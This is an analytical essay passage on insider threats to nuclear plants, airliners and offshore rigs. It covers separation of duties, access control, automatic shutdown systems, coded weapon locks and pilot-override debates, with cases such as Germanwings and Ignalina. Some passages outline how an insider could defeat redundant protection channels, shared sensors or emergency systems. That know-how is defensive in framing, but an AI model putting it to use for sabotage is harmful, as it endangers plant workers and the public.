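US Army officials had evidence of roughly this kind about Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. According to Bunn and Sagan, he had defended Osama bin Laden and justified suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors over several years. An FBI-led task force had also obtained emails between him and a foreign terrorist.

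Nobody removed him, partly because the process was slow and the army was short of people with his skills. His formal evaluations were all positive, even though he did his job badly. Each posting kept its own, more detailed notes but destroyed them when an officer moved on, so a new supervisor couldn't see a pattern. The army needed to keep the information it already had and make it easier to act on; looking for subtler signs would not have helped.

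Sharif Mobley's case is harder to judge. Mobley, an American from New Jersey, passed background checks and worked as a labourer for contractors at several nuclear plants in the eastern United States between 2002 and 2008. He then moved to Yemen, where the authorities arrested him in 2010 during a search for suspected al-Qaeda members. He shot a guard dead while trying to escape from a hospital, and Yemen later prosecuted him for the killing but not for terrorism.

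No public evidence shows that Mobley tampered with anything at the nuclear plants or planned to, although some people treat his case as proof that screening failed. Background checks could not have covered what he did after he left, and the plants had no duty to keep watching him. The man who left the Doel plant to fight for the Islamic State is a similar case. If either man had decided to attack while he still worked at a plant, the damage would have depended largely on which rooms he could enter and what he could do there alone.

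## How is one person's access and authority limited?

A plant can split access, authority and knowledge among several people so that no one worker has everything a malicious act requires. This works even if managers don't know who is malicious, but they have to keep the parts separate. That gets harder during repairs, emergencies and staff changes, and harder still on a computer network.

### Areas, duties, time and information

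The IAEA calls this approach compartmentalisation and recommends dividing four things.

The plant divides areas so that no single worker can reach all the equipment needed for a malicious act. It also has to review who may enter an area whenever the equipment inside changes. If engineers move the controls for pump B into pump A's room, everyone with a badge for that room can now stop both pumps.

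Dividing duties means, for example, that a technician who needs nuclear material from a vault cannot authorise its release. A written procedure specifies who may remove the material and when, and who must approve and record the removal.

Time limits restrict a badge to the hours when its owner has work to do. A badge limited to a 40-hour week doesn't work for the other 128 hours. Its owner can still do harm during a shift, but can't use the badge to come back alone after hours, when few people are around.

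Dividing information might mean that one office knows a shipment's route and another knows its date. This is probably the weakest of the four divisions, because people learn things from colleagues and from years on the job. Managers can't revoke that knowledge, such as where the cables run, the way they can cancel a badge.

The more people have access, the more likely it is that at least one of them is malicious. *Upgrading Security at Nuclear Power Plants in the Newly Independent States* (Bukharin, 1997) compared Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant in Arizona with 2,400 staff and 600 contractors, to a similar plant in the former Soviet Union where about 6,000 people could enter the protected area. If one person in 10,000 were malicious, the chance of at least one being on site would be about 26% with 3,000 people and 45% with 6,000.

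More people also gain access at predictable times. Bukharin cites Finnish experts who studied plants where two reactors share much of their supporting equipment. When one reactor shuts down for refuelling, many support workers come in, and the reactor still running becomes more vulnerable to sabotage.

### One repair, step by step

Suppose pump B needs a new seal while pump A keeps the reactor cool. A plant could divide the job like this:

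| Step | Who does it | What the division prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A technician reports the leak | The supervisor who approves repairs cannot invent a job unnoticed |
| Approval | The shift supervisor confirms that pump A works and sets a time | The technician cannot take B out of service while A is broken |
| Isolation | An operator shuts B's valves and cuts its power | The mechanic cannot choose which pump to shut down |
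| Repair | A mechanic whose badge opens B's room but not A's | The mechanic cannot disable A while B is out |
| Test | A second technician runs B and measures the flow | The mechanic cannot certify their own work |
| Return to service | An operator resets the valves, a colleague checks them and the supervisor accepts the record | Nobody can leave a working pump shut off without a second person missing it |

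The IAEA asks for equipment in the security system, such as badge-making machines, to be tested before it returns to service. The same step makes sense for a pump. The valve check has to come last, because a pump that has passed its test is useless if someone then shuts its supply valve.

These divisions make it harder for one person to disable the pump and hide it, but they don't ensure that the test will detect sabotage. A mechanic could fit a seal that fails after an hour, and the pump would pass a ten-minute test. The supervisor also has a lot of power, since they approve the job, choose its time and accept the result. If the night shift is short-staffed and the supervisor runs the test as well, most of the separation is lost.

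When work is scheduled in advance with the operations staff, a mechanic who turns up at a pump with no job planned will stand out. However, an insider can use the same schedule to find out when pump B will be out of service. The plant could show each team only its own jobs, but then fewer people would notice if someone had scheduled work on both pumps for the same day.

### Escorts, records and the end of a job

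Some people, such as a specialist called in to repair a crane, need to enter a sensitive area before anyone has checked whether they are trustworthy. The IAEA recommends giving them an escort who knows where they may go and what they may do there. American rules allow one escort for up to five visitors in a vital area and up to ten in the less sensitive protected area around it, as long as the escort can still control them. An escort with five visitors can probably keep them all in the right room, but can't watch everything they do at once.

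Access records should include failed attempts as well as successful ones. A wrong PIN may be a slip, but a series of wrong PINs at doors the person has no reason to open is worth asking about. Records can also narrow an investigation. If 500 people have badges but only 12 entered the pump room between its last good test and the discovery of the damage, investigators can start with those 12. They still have to allow for someone who borrowed a badge or followed a colleague through the door.

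When a person's job ends, the plant has to cancel their badge and computer accounts. It also has to change any passwords, door codes and encryption keys they shared with others, because the person may still know them.

Delays in cancelling badges leave former workers with access to a site. Suppose 1,000 contractors leave each year and their badges stay active for an average of ten days afterward. At any moment, about 27 former workers can still get in. If the site cancels badges within half a day on average, the number falls to between one and two.

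Old permissions are easier to overlook when someone changes jobs within the plant than when they leave, because they still need a badge. A technician who moves from pump A's team to pump B's and keeps both sets of permissions can disable both pumps. American nuclear plants must have a manager reapprove the list of people with access to vital areas at least every 31 days. This should catch such cases, unless the manager reapproves last month's list without checking it.

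Senior people can also overrule a restriction. During a conflict between Indira Gandhi's government and Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving her Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her compound. According to Bunn and Sagan, she refused because she thought it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Sikh guards later killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for personal or political reasons.

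I find this example less clear-cut than they do. The restriction would have applied to every Sikh guard because of their religion, and treating loyal staff as suspects can create the grievances that security managers fear. A rule limiting what any single guard could do would have been easier to justify.

### Permissions on a computer network

Under least privilege, an engineer who only needs to read pump B's temperature gets an account that can read it but can't stop the pump. Programs are limited in the same way, so one that only produces a daily report can't change settings.

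Security zones divide a network into sections and control what passes between them. A plant might let its control system send readings to the office but block any command coming back. The IAEA recommends using zones to isolate security systems and advises against any remote access to critical systems.

*Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone, 2015) describes a plant that lacked this separation. In January 2003, the Slammer computer worm infected a consultant's network and spread to the corporate network of the company that ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. That network was connected directly to a system at the plant, with no firewall in between. The worm produced so much traffic that a display of reactor safety data was unavailable for almost five hours. The reactor was not running at the time.

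Nobody aimed the worm at Davis-Besse, but an insider could have used the same connection on purpose. Baylon and colleagues also found that contractors sometimes install connections to a plant's network that nobody documents or that everyone later forgets. A list of who may enter each zone is of little use if the plant doesn't know about every connection into it.

Many industrial control systems cannot check who is sending a command, because their designers in the 1960s did not expect attacks. An operator's screen may require a password, but if the pump controller executes any correctly formatted command, someone who can connect a laptop to the network can operate the pump without the password.

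For critical changes, a plant can require two people's approval. One engineer writes a new program for the pump controller and another reviews it. The system then calculates a digital fingerprint of the approved file and installs only a file that matches it. Without this check, the first engineer could show the reviewer one version and install another. The reviewer must also understand the program well enough to spot a harmful line, just as the second person under a two-person rule for physical work must understand the task.

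The IAEA warns that measures that delay an intruder, such as locked doors, may not work against an insider who can use existing credentials, because someone with a valid password may need only seconds. It therefore puts more emphasis on prevention and, most of all, on detection and response. In practice, this means giving out fewer powerful accounts, watching for unusual commands, and keeping backup copies in a separate area with its own access controls.

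### The Ignalina case

The case that writers on nuclear computer security often cite is from the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which had two reactors of the Chernobyl type. In 1992, the authorities arrested a programmer who worked there. Newspapers reported the arrest that June, but the accounts of what he did don't match:

| Source | What was affected | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Computers that operated the reactors | An accusation of "premeditated sabotage" |
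| The Christian Science Monitor | The plant's safety program | He "may have" introduced a virus |
| Bukharin | A computer controlling auxiliary systems | Stated as fact |
| Baylon and colleagues | The industrial control system | Stated as fact, with little harm done |

The Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Union Is Dead but Nuclear Program Has Dangerous Half-Life* (1992), and The Christian Science Monitor, in *Chernobyl in Lithuania?*, both reported on the case while it was still open. The two later accounts sound more certain but add little independent evidence. Bukharin relied on a single radio report from February 1992, and Baylon and colleagues cite Bukharin as one of their two sources.

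The arrest is well supported, but the sabotage is best treated as an allegation. According to Baylon and colleagues, the man claimed he wanted to expose the plant's weaknesses. Three years later, a Russian security official said the incident could have led to a disaster like Chernobyl. That claim is hard to assess because the sources disagree about which computer was involved.

If the allegation is true, a programmer put harmful code on a working system without anyone else's approval. Screening might not have stopped him, since he needed computer access for his job. Having someone else review the code and a separate person install it would have been more likely to stop him.

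### Airport workers

Airports have to let thousands of baggage handlers, cleaners, caterers, mechanics and other workers near aircraft. In the United States, workers need a badge to enter restricted areas without an escort. To get one, they must pass a fingerprint-based check for certain crimes in the previous ten years, and the government compares their details with its terrorism watchlists. European rules require airports to screen staff when they enter the most sensitive areas, while American airports have relied more on random searches.

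Two American cases tested different parts of this system. On 7 December 1987, a man whom USAir had recently dismissed for theft used the airline identification he still had to bypass the passenger checkpoint with a revolver. He boarded a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, Pacific Southwest Airlines flight 1771, which was also carrying his former manager. USAir had bought Pacific Southwest earlier that year. After he fired shots on board, the aircraft crashed, killing all 43 people.

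By then he no longer had any right to access, so better procedures for withdrawing it could have stopped him from using it. The Federal Aviation Administration tightened the screening of airline employees and the recovery of identification from those who left. In 1989, it issued a rule requiring larger airports to install access systems that could immediately refuse entry to anyone whose authorisation had changed. The systems also had to be able to limit people to particular areas and times, two of the divisions the IAEA recommends.

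Cancelling a badge would not have helped in the second case. On 10 August 2018, a Horizon Air ground worker took an empty Bombardier Q400, a 76-seat turboprop airliner, from Seattle–Tacoma airport. He flew it for more than an hour and then crashed on a small island, killing only himself. The Federal Bureau of Investigation found that he had acted alone and had probably crashed on purpose, but it could not establish a clear motive.

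The Horizon worker was a current employee who had a valid badge and had passed his background check. His job included towing aircraft, so he had a reason to be near them and knew how to move them. Towing an airliner normally takes two people, one to drive the tractor and one to work the brakes in the cockpit, but he turned the aircraft around by himself. He was not a pilot and seems to have learned some of what he needed from videos and computer games, so restricting access to the airline's own manuals would have made little difference.

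The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees American airport security, published a strategy on insider threats in 2020 and in 2023 ordered airports to search more of their workers. Searches might have found the revolver in 1987, but the Horizon worker didn't need to bring anything. A locked cockpit, or a rule requiring a second person to be present before anyone could move an aircraft, would have addressed his case more directly. However, locks could delay ground crews, who sometimes have to move a parked aircraft quickly, for instance away from a fire.

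### What the limits cost

Dividing knowledge can hide a hazard from the people who would recognise it. In March 2008, an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch plant in Georgia. The update synchronised data between that computer and one of the plant's control systems, and restarting the computer briefly reset the control system's data to zero. The zeros registered as a shortage of cooling water in the reactor, and the safety system shut it down for 48 hours.

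No secrecy rule caused the Hatch shutdown, and the safety system erred in the safe direction. But the plant needed someone who understood both networks, and dividing knowledge more strictly would have made such a person even harder to find. A reasonable compromise is to restrict details that would mainly help an attacker, such as weaknesses in the alarm system, and to have someone review every change for its effects on the whole plant.

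The administrators who run the access system are also hard to limit. Someone who can create badges or computer accounts can give themselves whatever permissions they lack, and may be able to delete the record afterwards. The IAEA recommends more frequent and thorough checks on network administrators than on, for example, personnel staff. It also recommends that plants protect badge-making equipment and have both the guards and the computer security team respond to any unauthorised change to access permissions.

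A plant can divide the administrators' work too. One administrator could create accounts, another could approve powerful permissions, and a separate team could keep the logs on a machine that neither administrator can alter. The plant usually still needs an emergency account that can override everything in case the access system fails. It could split that account's password between two people and set off an alarm whenever anyone uses the account.

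The most serious drawback of restricting access is delay in an emergency. Suppose operators urgently need to enter a locked pump room once every 100 years, and the lock makes them too late one time in 50. The lock then causes 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 failures a year, or two every 10,000 years. If it also prevents two equally harmful acts of sabotage in that time, it has no net benefit. Giving the shift supervisor an emergency key might make operators too late only one time in 500, which would cut the number of failures the lock causes by 90%.

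The IAEA's rule of choosing the lowest overall risk applies here too, provided that security stays sufficient. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because engineers can time how long it takes to open a door but nobody knows how many acts of sabotage the lock prevents. It is easier to look for arrangements that reduce the delay without giving up much security. For example, a door can open freely from the inside, so that people can escape, but require a badge from the outside.

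American regulations require nuclear plants to design their access controls so that authorised emergency staff can get in quickly. A licensed senior operator can also approve the suspension of security measures when necessary in an emergency. This leaves the decision to someone who understands the reactor, but it also gives that person another power they could misuse.

An insider could also create an emergency, or fake one, to get doors opened. The IAEA advises plants to write their emergency access rules in advance and to assume that someone responding to the emergency could be an adversary. Locks can also help an insider who shuts themselves in with the equipment to keep responders out. A plant might therefore let the emergency key work immediately but have its use alert the control room. The plant would then send a second person to the area and check the equipment there before returning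 to normal operation.

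## Can a reactor or an aircraft refuse a destructive command?

Engineers can build a machine to block a harmful command whoever gives it, so nobody has to judge who is malicious. This works best when the machine has a safe state it can reach and stay in without its operator. A reactor can shut itself down, and some designs can then cool themselves for days. A nuclear weapon is safest when it does nothing. An airliner in flight has no comparable state, because it has to keep flying until somebody or something lands it. Automatic protection is therefore a much stronger defence against insiders in a reactor than in a cockpit.

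### Automatic shutdown

A reactor's protection system measures quantities such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and shuts the reactor down if one of them passes a limit. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the fuel. When the system cuts the current, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. A power failure has the same effect, so someone who cuts the magnets' cable shuts the reactor down.

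Many plants have four separate protection channels, each with its own sensors, and the reactor shuts down if any two of them detect a problem. A single broken sensor can then neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing when needed. The system misses an emergency only if at least three channels fail, which has a probability of about 4 in a million if the failures are independent. An insider who makes some of the channels show normal readings all the time quickly uses up this margin:

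| Channels an insider has disabled | Chance that the system misses an emergency |
|---:|---|
| 0 | about 4 in a million |
| 1 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| 2 | about 2 in 100 |
| 3 | certain |

Four identical channels can also share a design flaw, so engineers add diversity by measuring different quantities or using different equipment. If a coolant pump stops, the flow drops and the temperature soon rises. Someone who falsified the flow readings to hide this would have to falsify the temperature readings too.

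Operators can shut a reactor down by hand at any time, but they can't easily stop an automatic shutdown. American design standards require a protective action to run to completion once it has started. The operators and the automatic system can therefore each make the reactor safer independently. This design is a good defence against a malicious operator in the control room, but a weaker one against malicious technicians who maintain the protection system.

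An accidental failure at the Salem plant in New Jersey showed how much depends on those technicians. In February 1983, the protection system signalled for a shutdown, but neither of the two circuit breakers that should have cut power to the rods opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Poor maintenance had affected the same part in both breakers. A saboteur with a maintenance technician's access could have caused the same fault, and with an accomplice at the controls, the manual shutdown might not have happened. The NRC responded in 1984 by requiring backup equipment independent of the main shutdown system.

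### Cooling without operators

The fuel still needs cooling after a shutdown. A day later, a large reactor gives off very roughly 20 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away about 30 tonnes of water an hour. In older plants, operators can turn off the pumps that replace this water. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically, but operators misread the situation and cut back the flow, and part of the core melted. An insider who wanted to damage the reactor could have done the same thing.

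Passive cooling uses gravity, evaporation and the natural rise of hot water instead of pumps. The Westinghouse AP1000, which operates in China and the US state of Georgia, can cool itself for 72 hours after an accident it is designed to withstand, without operator action or outside power. Heat passes through the steel vessel around the reactor, and water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside and evaporates.

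This greatly limits what a malicious operator can do. It also gives other people three days to notice that something is wrong, replace the shift and arrange more water. But a passive system still needs a full tank, working sensors and valves that open. An insider with maintenance access and several weeks could put one of these out of order before an emergency. Plants therefore need independent tests and divided maintenance duties, though a system with fewer moving parts should be easier to inspect.

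An insider might also act before the plant opens. The IAEA applies its guidance on insiders to design, construction and commissioning as well as operation. Software needs particular care because all four protection channels may run the same program. A programmer who hides a fault in that program could disable all four channels without entering the separate rooms that house them.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

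A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that blocks the arming circuits until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where allied forces would have delivered some of them in a war.

The lock separates access to a weapon from the authority to use it, because the soldiers who guard the weapon need a code controlled by officials who don't have the weapon. Two guards who conspire can defeat the two-person rule, but they still can't arm the weapon without the code. Later versions of the lock also stop accepting codes after a few wrong attempts. If a code has six digits and the lock allows five guesses, a thief has a 5 in a million chance of guessing it.

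A thief with enough time and expertise might try to get around the lock, so designers put it deep inside the weapon, where it is hard to reach without damaging it. The code may be easier to compromise. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the US Air Force kept a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. If Blair was right, the lock gave almost no protection against the crews it was meant to restrain.

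Coded locks can stop people from carrying out a legitimate order if the code can't reach them. Britain has not fitted such locks to its submarine missiles, partly because a crew might have to act after an attack had destroyed the government. Protection against an unauthorized launch therefore depends more on the crew's discipline and on the need for several people to cooperate.

### What flight envelope protection limits

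Many modern airliners have flight envelope protection, in which computers between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail prevent some dangerous manoeuvres. On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, a pilot can't bank beyond 67 degrees or point the nose more than 30 degrees above the horizon or 15 degrees below it. The computers also prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and limit the forces on the airframe. Boeing's 777 has similar limits, but the pilots can exceed them by pushing or pulling harder.

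These limits restrict how the aircraft flies but not where it goes, as the 2015 Germanwings crash shows. According to the BEA, the co-pilot selected an altitude of 100 feet, the lowest setting available on the A320, and raised the selected speed in steps to 350 knots, the highest. The aircraft descended at an average of about 3,500 feet a minute on a path of roughly four degrees, compared with about three degrees for a normal landing approach. The autopilot stayed on until the end, and the flight data showed no fault that could have contributed to the crash.

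A ground-proximity warning, "Terrain, Pull Up", sounded for the last 25 seconds, when the aircraft was less than about five kilometres from the mountainside. The system could warn the pilot but could not control the aircraft.

An automatic check of the selected altitude against a terrain map could have rejected 100 feet over the Alps. But the co-pilot could then have switched off the autopilot and flown into the mountain by hand, so the check would have to cover manual flying too. It would also have to allow low flight near runways, where Japan Airlines flight 350 crashed in 1982.

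### Aircraft that avoid the ground or land themselves

Some military jets have a system that pulls them away from the ground. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to its F-16 fighters in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of room to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. In 2016, it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The air force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

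These results are good evidence that the system helps pilots who are unconscious or disoriented. They don't show that it would stop a malicious pilot, who could override it. Engineers included the override partly because a fighter may need to fly very low on purpose.

An airliner would also have to start pulling up earlier. An aircraft flying at speed v that pulls up at n times the force of gravity (g) follows a curve with a radius of roughly v²/((n − 1)g). If it starts in a dive at angle γ, it loses this much height before levelling out:

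height lost = radius × (1 − cos γ)

A fighter pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 200 metres a second and 5 g loses about 140 metres of altitude. An airliner doing the same at 2.5 g, the usual structural limit, loses about 360 metres. The airliner's system would therefore need a larger safety margin and would be more likely to intervene unnecessarily at mountain airports.

Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system that can fly a light aircraft to an airport and land it without a pilot's help. The US regulator first certified it in 2020, and it is now in more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models (Walsh, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, 2026). American and European regulators approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 Pro in September 2026. On that aircraft, it can choose an airport and talk to air traffic control if the pilot is incapacitated (Ryan, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*,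 2026). The Epic E1000 AX has activation buttons throughout the cabin, so a passenger can start the landing (Ryan, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*, 2026).

Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency was in Colorado on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports that controllers could not reach the crew and that the system landed the aircraft near Denver. But the pilots were conscious. BNT News' *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет* reports that, according to the company that owns the aircraft, they had put on oxygen masks and then chosen to leave Autoland on, and were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

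The Colorado landing shows that Autoland can work outside a test flight, but neither pilot was trying to stop it. The cabin buttons could help passengers whose pilot has collapsed, but a pilot who wants to crash can cancel Autoland by disconnecting the autopilot.

### Taking control from the cockpit

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers looked for ways to take control away from whoever was in the cockpit. Edward Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed "Soft Walls", in which the aircraft would carry a map of forbidden airspace. As it approached a boundary, its computers would steer it away more and more strongly, even if the pilot resisted. The system would need no commands from the ground. It could protect a city centre from a hijacker or a malicious pilot, but would not have prevented the Germanwings crash unless the map also treated mountains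 as forbidden.

In 2006, Boeing patented a system that would automatically fly an aircraft to a landing. Once it was activated, nobody on board could switch it off. SAFEE, a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2008, also studied automatic protection for hijacked aircraft. No airline is known to use such a system.

If people on the ground can take control of an aircraft, they become insiders too. A malicious pilot can crash one aircraft, but a ground operator or a hacker might be able to crash many. There have been two officially recognised deliberate airliner crashes since 2013, or about one every six and a half years. If a takeover system prevented every such crash, but an attacker who got into it could crash ten aircraft before anyone shut it down, one successful attack every 65 years would destroy as many aircraft as the system saved.

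In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (2025), Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck discuss replacing an airliner's second pilot with a ground operator. They identify the security and reliability of the radio link as one of the main unsolved problems, and say that backup remote control is still at the research stage in civil aviation. Attackers already jam satellite navigation signals and send false ones, which could mislead both a remote pilot and an automatic system.

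Encryption and a second operator's approval would reduce the risk, but they don't remove the need to trust someone. The ground station would need the same screening, divided duties and access controls as the cockpit. Its operators might have only minutes to decide whether a pilot was malicious or had a broken radio.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have their own reasons for wanting more automation. They have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots an airline needs on board. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. A later step, single-pilot operations, would leave one pilot on board for the whole flight.

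EASA commissioned research on whether either arrangement could be as safe as two pilots. It concluded that nobody can sufficiently demonstrate this with current cockpits, even for the cruise. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) found no technical substitute for a second pilot who checks the first one's decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. In another experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone.

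The arrangement would also give a malicious pilot more time. The simulated rest periods lasted up to 150 minutes, whereas the Germanwings descent took just over ten. A pilot woken in an emergency may need up to 35 minutes to become fully alert. Yet Rutten and colleagues list only bombs, hijackings and unruly passengers as security threats for this arrangement. They mention mental health problems under incapacitation but don't analyse a pilot who deliberately attacks the flight.

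Much of the proposed technology would miss a malicious pilot. A camera that watches for closing eyes, or a button the pilot must press periodically, can detect someone who has fainted, but not someone who stays awake and presses the button. Software that flags illogical commands would be more useful, since it might have flagged the Germanwings altitude setting at once. But a flag would only help if someone else, or an automatic system, could then intervene.

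The best figures in favour of a second pilot concern illness. In the single-pilot report, Rutten and colleagues cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989. Thirty-two cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. In the 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed safely each time. These figures are old and come from different aircraft, so they don't measure how much safer a second pilot makes a modern airliner. They also don't show whether a second pilot protects against malice, because the sick pilots were not trying to stop their colleagues.

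The European pilots' association, ECA, opposed both arrangements from the start. In its position paper, it objected that they would remove highly qualified safety professionals from the cockpit, and that the first arrangement was meant to stretch the limits on pilots' working hours. Pilots have jobs at stake, but the research supports their main safety concern. ECA thinks the idea has stalled for now, according to FLYER.

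EASA has not permanently ruled out smaller crews, but it now plans to focus on new technology for two-pilot cockpits. A future "Smart Cockpit" would need to monitor the pilot's alertness, reduce workload and include a way to prevent security threats before the agency reconsidered. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* adds autonomous safety backups to these requirements.

On 28 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration said it would stop granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* reports that these aircraft had about twice the accident rate of other Citations flown by one pilot. This doesn't show that a second pilot halves the risk, because the comparison is between two groups of single-pilot aircraft and relies on assumptions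 about how many pilots were on board. Thirteen of the 14 exemption holders in one category had failed to respond to the agency or to meet the conditions. The agency also found incomplete and falsified records of pilots' checks, which weakens a safety case that depends on special training.

### Who should have final authority?

Supporters of automatic limits argue that every other defence on an aircraft eventually depends on the pilot, who can ignore warnings and switch off some protections. If the pilot is the attacker, they say, only a limit the pilot can't override will work. The Germanwings crash is strong evidence for this argument, since the co-pilot ignored the warnings and used normal commands to crash the aircraft.

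Pilots reply that automation can be wrong too, and that someone has to be able to stop it. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched sharply downwards over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. Because of faulty data, its flight envelope protection had pushed the nose down in response to a stall that was not happening. The crew regained control and landed.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high. Pilots could switch off the motor that MCAS used, but first they had to recognise the problem while dealing with several alarms. The second crew switched it off but then could not correct the aircraft's trim by hand at high speed. A system built to overpower a malicious pilot, which MCAS was not, would be even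 harder for an honest crew to stop.

Boeing's changes to MCAS after the accidents show how to make an automatic limit safer. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and can't push harder than the pilots can pull. Comparing sensors would also suit an anti-sabotage system, but letting the pilots overpower it would defeat its purpose, because a malicious pilot could do so too.

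A rough calculation shows how reliable such a system would have to be. Airlines operate very roughly 40 million flights a year. Suppose a limit that pilots can't override stopped every deliberate crash, but activated wrongly on one flight in 10 million, and one in ten of those errors caused a crash. It would cause a crash about every two and a half years and prevent one every six and a half. To prevent more crashes than it caused, it would have to activate wrongly on fewer than about one flight in 26 million.

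One compromise is to let pilots override the limit only if two of them agree. Under this rule, the Germanwings co-pilot could not have cancelled an automatic climb, because the captain was outside the cockpit. But an honest pilot whose colleague had collapsed could not cancel a faulty climb. The system could let a single pilot override the limit if a cabin crew member confirmed the emergency from outside the cockpit, though this might take too long close to the ground.

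Airlines could first run such a system without letting it take control, and record when it would have done so. At the break-even error rate, a year of data from 40 million flights would contain only one or two errors, so regulators would need several years of records, or very good simulations, before they could justify taking the override away from pilots.

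## How do offshore installations protect themselves from their own workers?

Offshore installations protect themselves mainly with equipment and procedures designed for accidents, which also make sabotage harder. A producing platform, like a reactor, can shut down to a fairly safe state. Valves close off the wells, and the gas left in the pipes burns at the flare. A rig is harder to make safe while it is drilling, because the well stays open to the oil and gas in the rock until somebody seals it. The security rules against deliberate harm mostly concern outsiders.

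### A small crew far from help

When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, 126 people were on board. Only seven worked for BP, the company in charge of the well, and 79 worked for Transocean, which owned the rig. The rest came from contractors that supplied services such as cementing and drilling fluid. An offshore supervisor may have known a contractor for only a few weeks, and so is less likely than a manager at a nuclear plant to notice a change in that person's behaviour. But crews usually live together for two or three weeks at a time, which partly makes up for this.

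The crew of an offshore platform have to stop an attack themselves, because help from outside is slow and most platforms, unlike nuclear plants, have no armed guards. The police first have to assemble a team, and a helicopter flying at 140 knots then needs more than an hour to cover 150 nautical miles. In bad weather, it may not be able to land at all.

Because the installation is isolated, an insider who causes a fire or a blowout (an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas from the well) will probably face it along with everyone else. The Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven people. This danger should discourage anyone who wants to survive, but it doesn't deter people who can access the equipment from land.

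Many companies now run part of their offshore operations from land. Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, moved control of its Ivar Aasen platform to a control room in Trondheim in 2019. *Evolution and Trends of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents Since 2017* (Grubbs, Stoddard and colleagues, 2022) describes a wider trend of connecting industrial control systems to company networks and the internet, which makes the systems easier to attack.

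### What an insider could affect

The first barrier in a well is the weight of the drilling fluid. The pressure at the bottom is:

pressure = density × gravity × depth

In a well 4,000 metres deep, fluid 1.5 times as dense as water exerts a pressure of about 59 million pascals at the bottom, or roughly 580 times atmospheric pressure. If the pressure in the rock there is higher, oil and gas enter the well, and more fluid comes back to the rig than the pumps send down.

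The driller watches for oil, gas or water unexpectedly entering the well, and on many rigs a "mud logger" from another company does too. An insider who wanted to hide such a flow would have to deceive both of them. The companies divide the work this way to catch honest mistakes, but separating the duties also helps protect against insiders. It works less well if both people rely on the same sensors, because tampering with those sensors could deceive them both.

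The blowout preventer is the next barrier. Crews can usually close it from more than one control panel, so a single driller can't keep the well open by refusing to act. Many floating rigs also have an automatic backup that closes the well if the preventer loses power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. Maintenance workers are harder to guard against, because the preventer's valves share control equipment and one technician may work on all of it.

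The emergency shutdown system closes valves and stops machinery. Hydraulic or air pressure holds many of the valves open against a spring, so they close if the pressure fails, much as a reactor's control rods fall when the current stops. Workers can trigger a shutdown from buttons around the platform. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive but usually safe. An insider who wanted to stop the system from working when it was needed would have to interfere with the sensors, the logic or the valves.

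Fire and gas detectors can start a shutdown automatically, but crews often have to switch some of them off for maintenance or welding. A disabled detector therefore looks less suspicious than it would in a system that nobody normally touches.

Floating units also have to stay in place. A drilling ship can use dynamic positioning, in which computers run propellers called thrusters to hold it over the well. If it drifts too far, the crew can cut the drill pipe, seal the well and disconnect, usually within about a minute. One person usually controls the ship's position and the driller can disconnect it from the well, so the driller may be able to limit the harm if the person controlling the position is malicious.

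The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has guidelines on dynamic positioning that require better-protected ships to hold position after any single fault. Designers must count a single "inadvertent act" as a fault if it is reasonably probable, but they do not have to count a deliberate act. The analysis can therefore leave out an operator who wants to move the ship off the well, just as aircraft certification leaves out a malicious pilot.

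### The Pacific Energy Resources case

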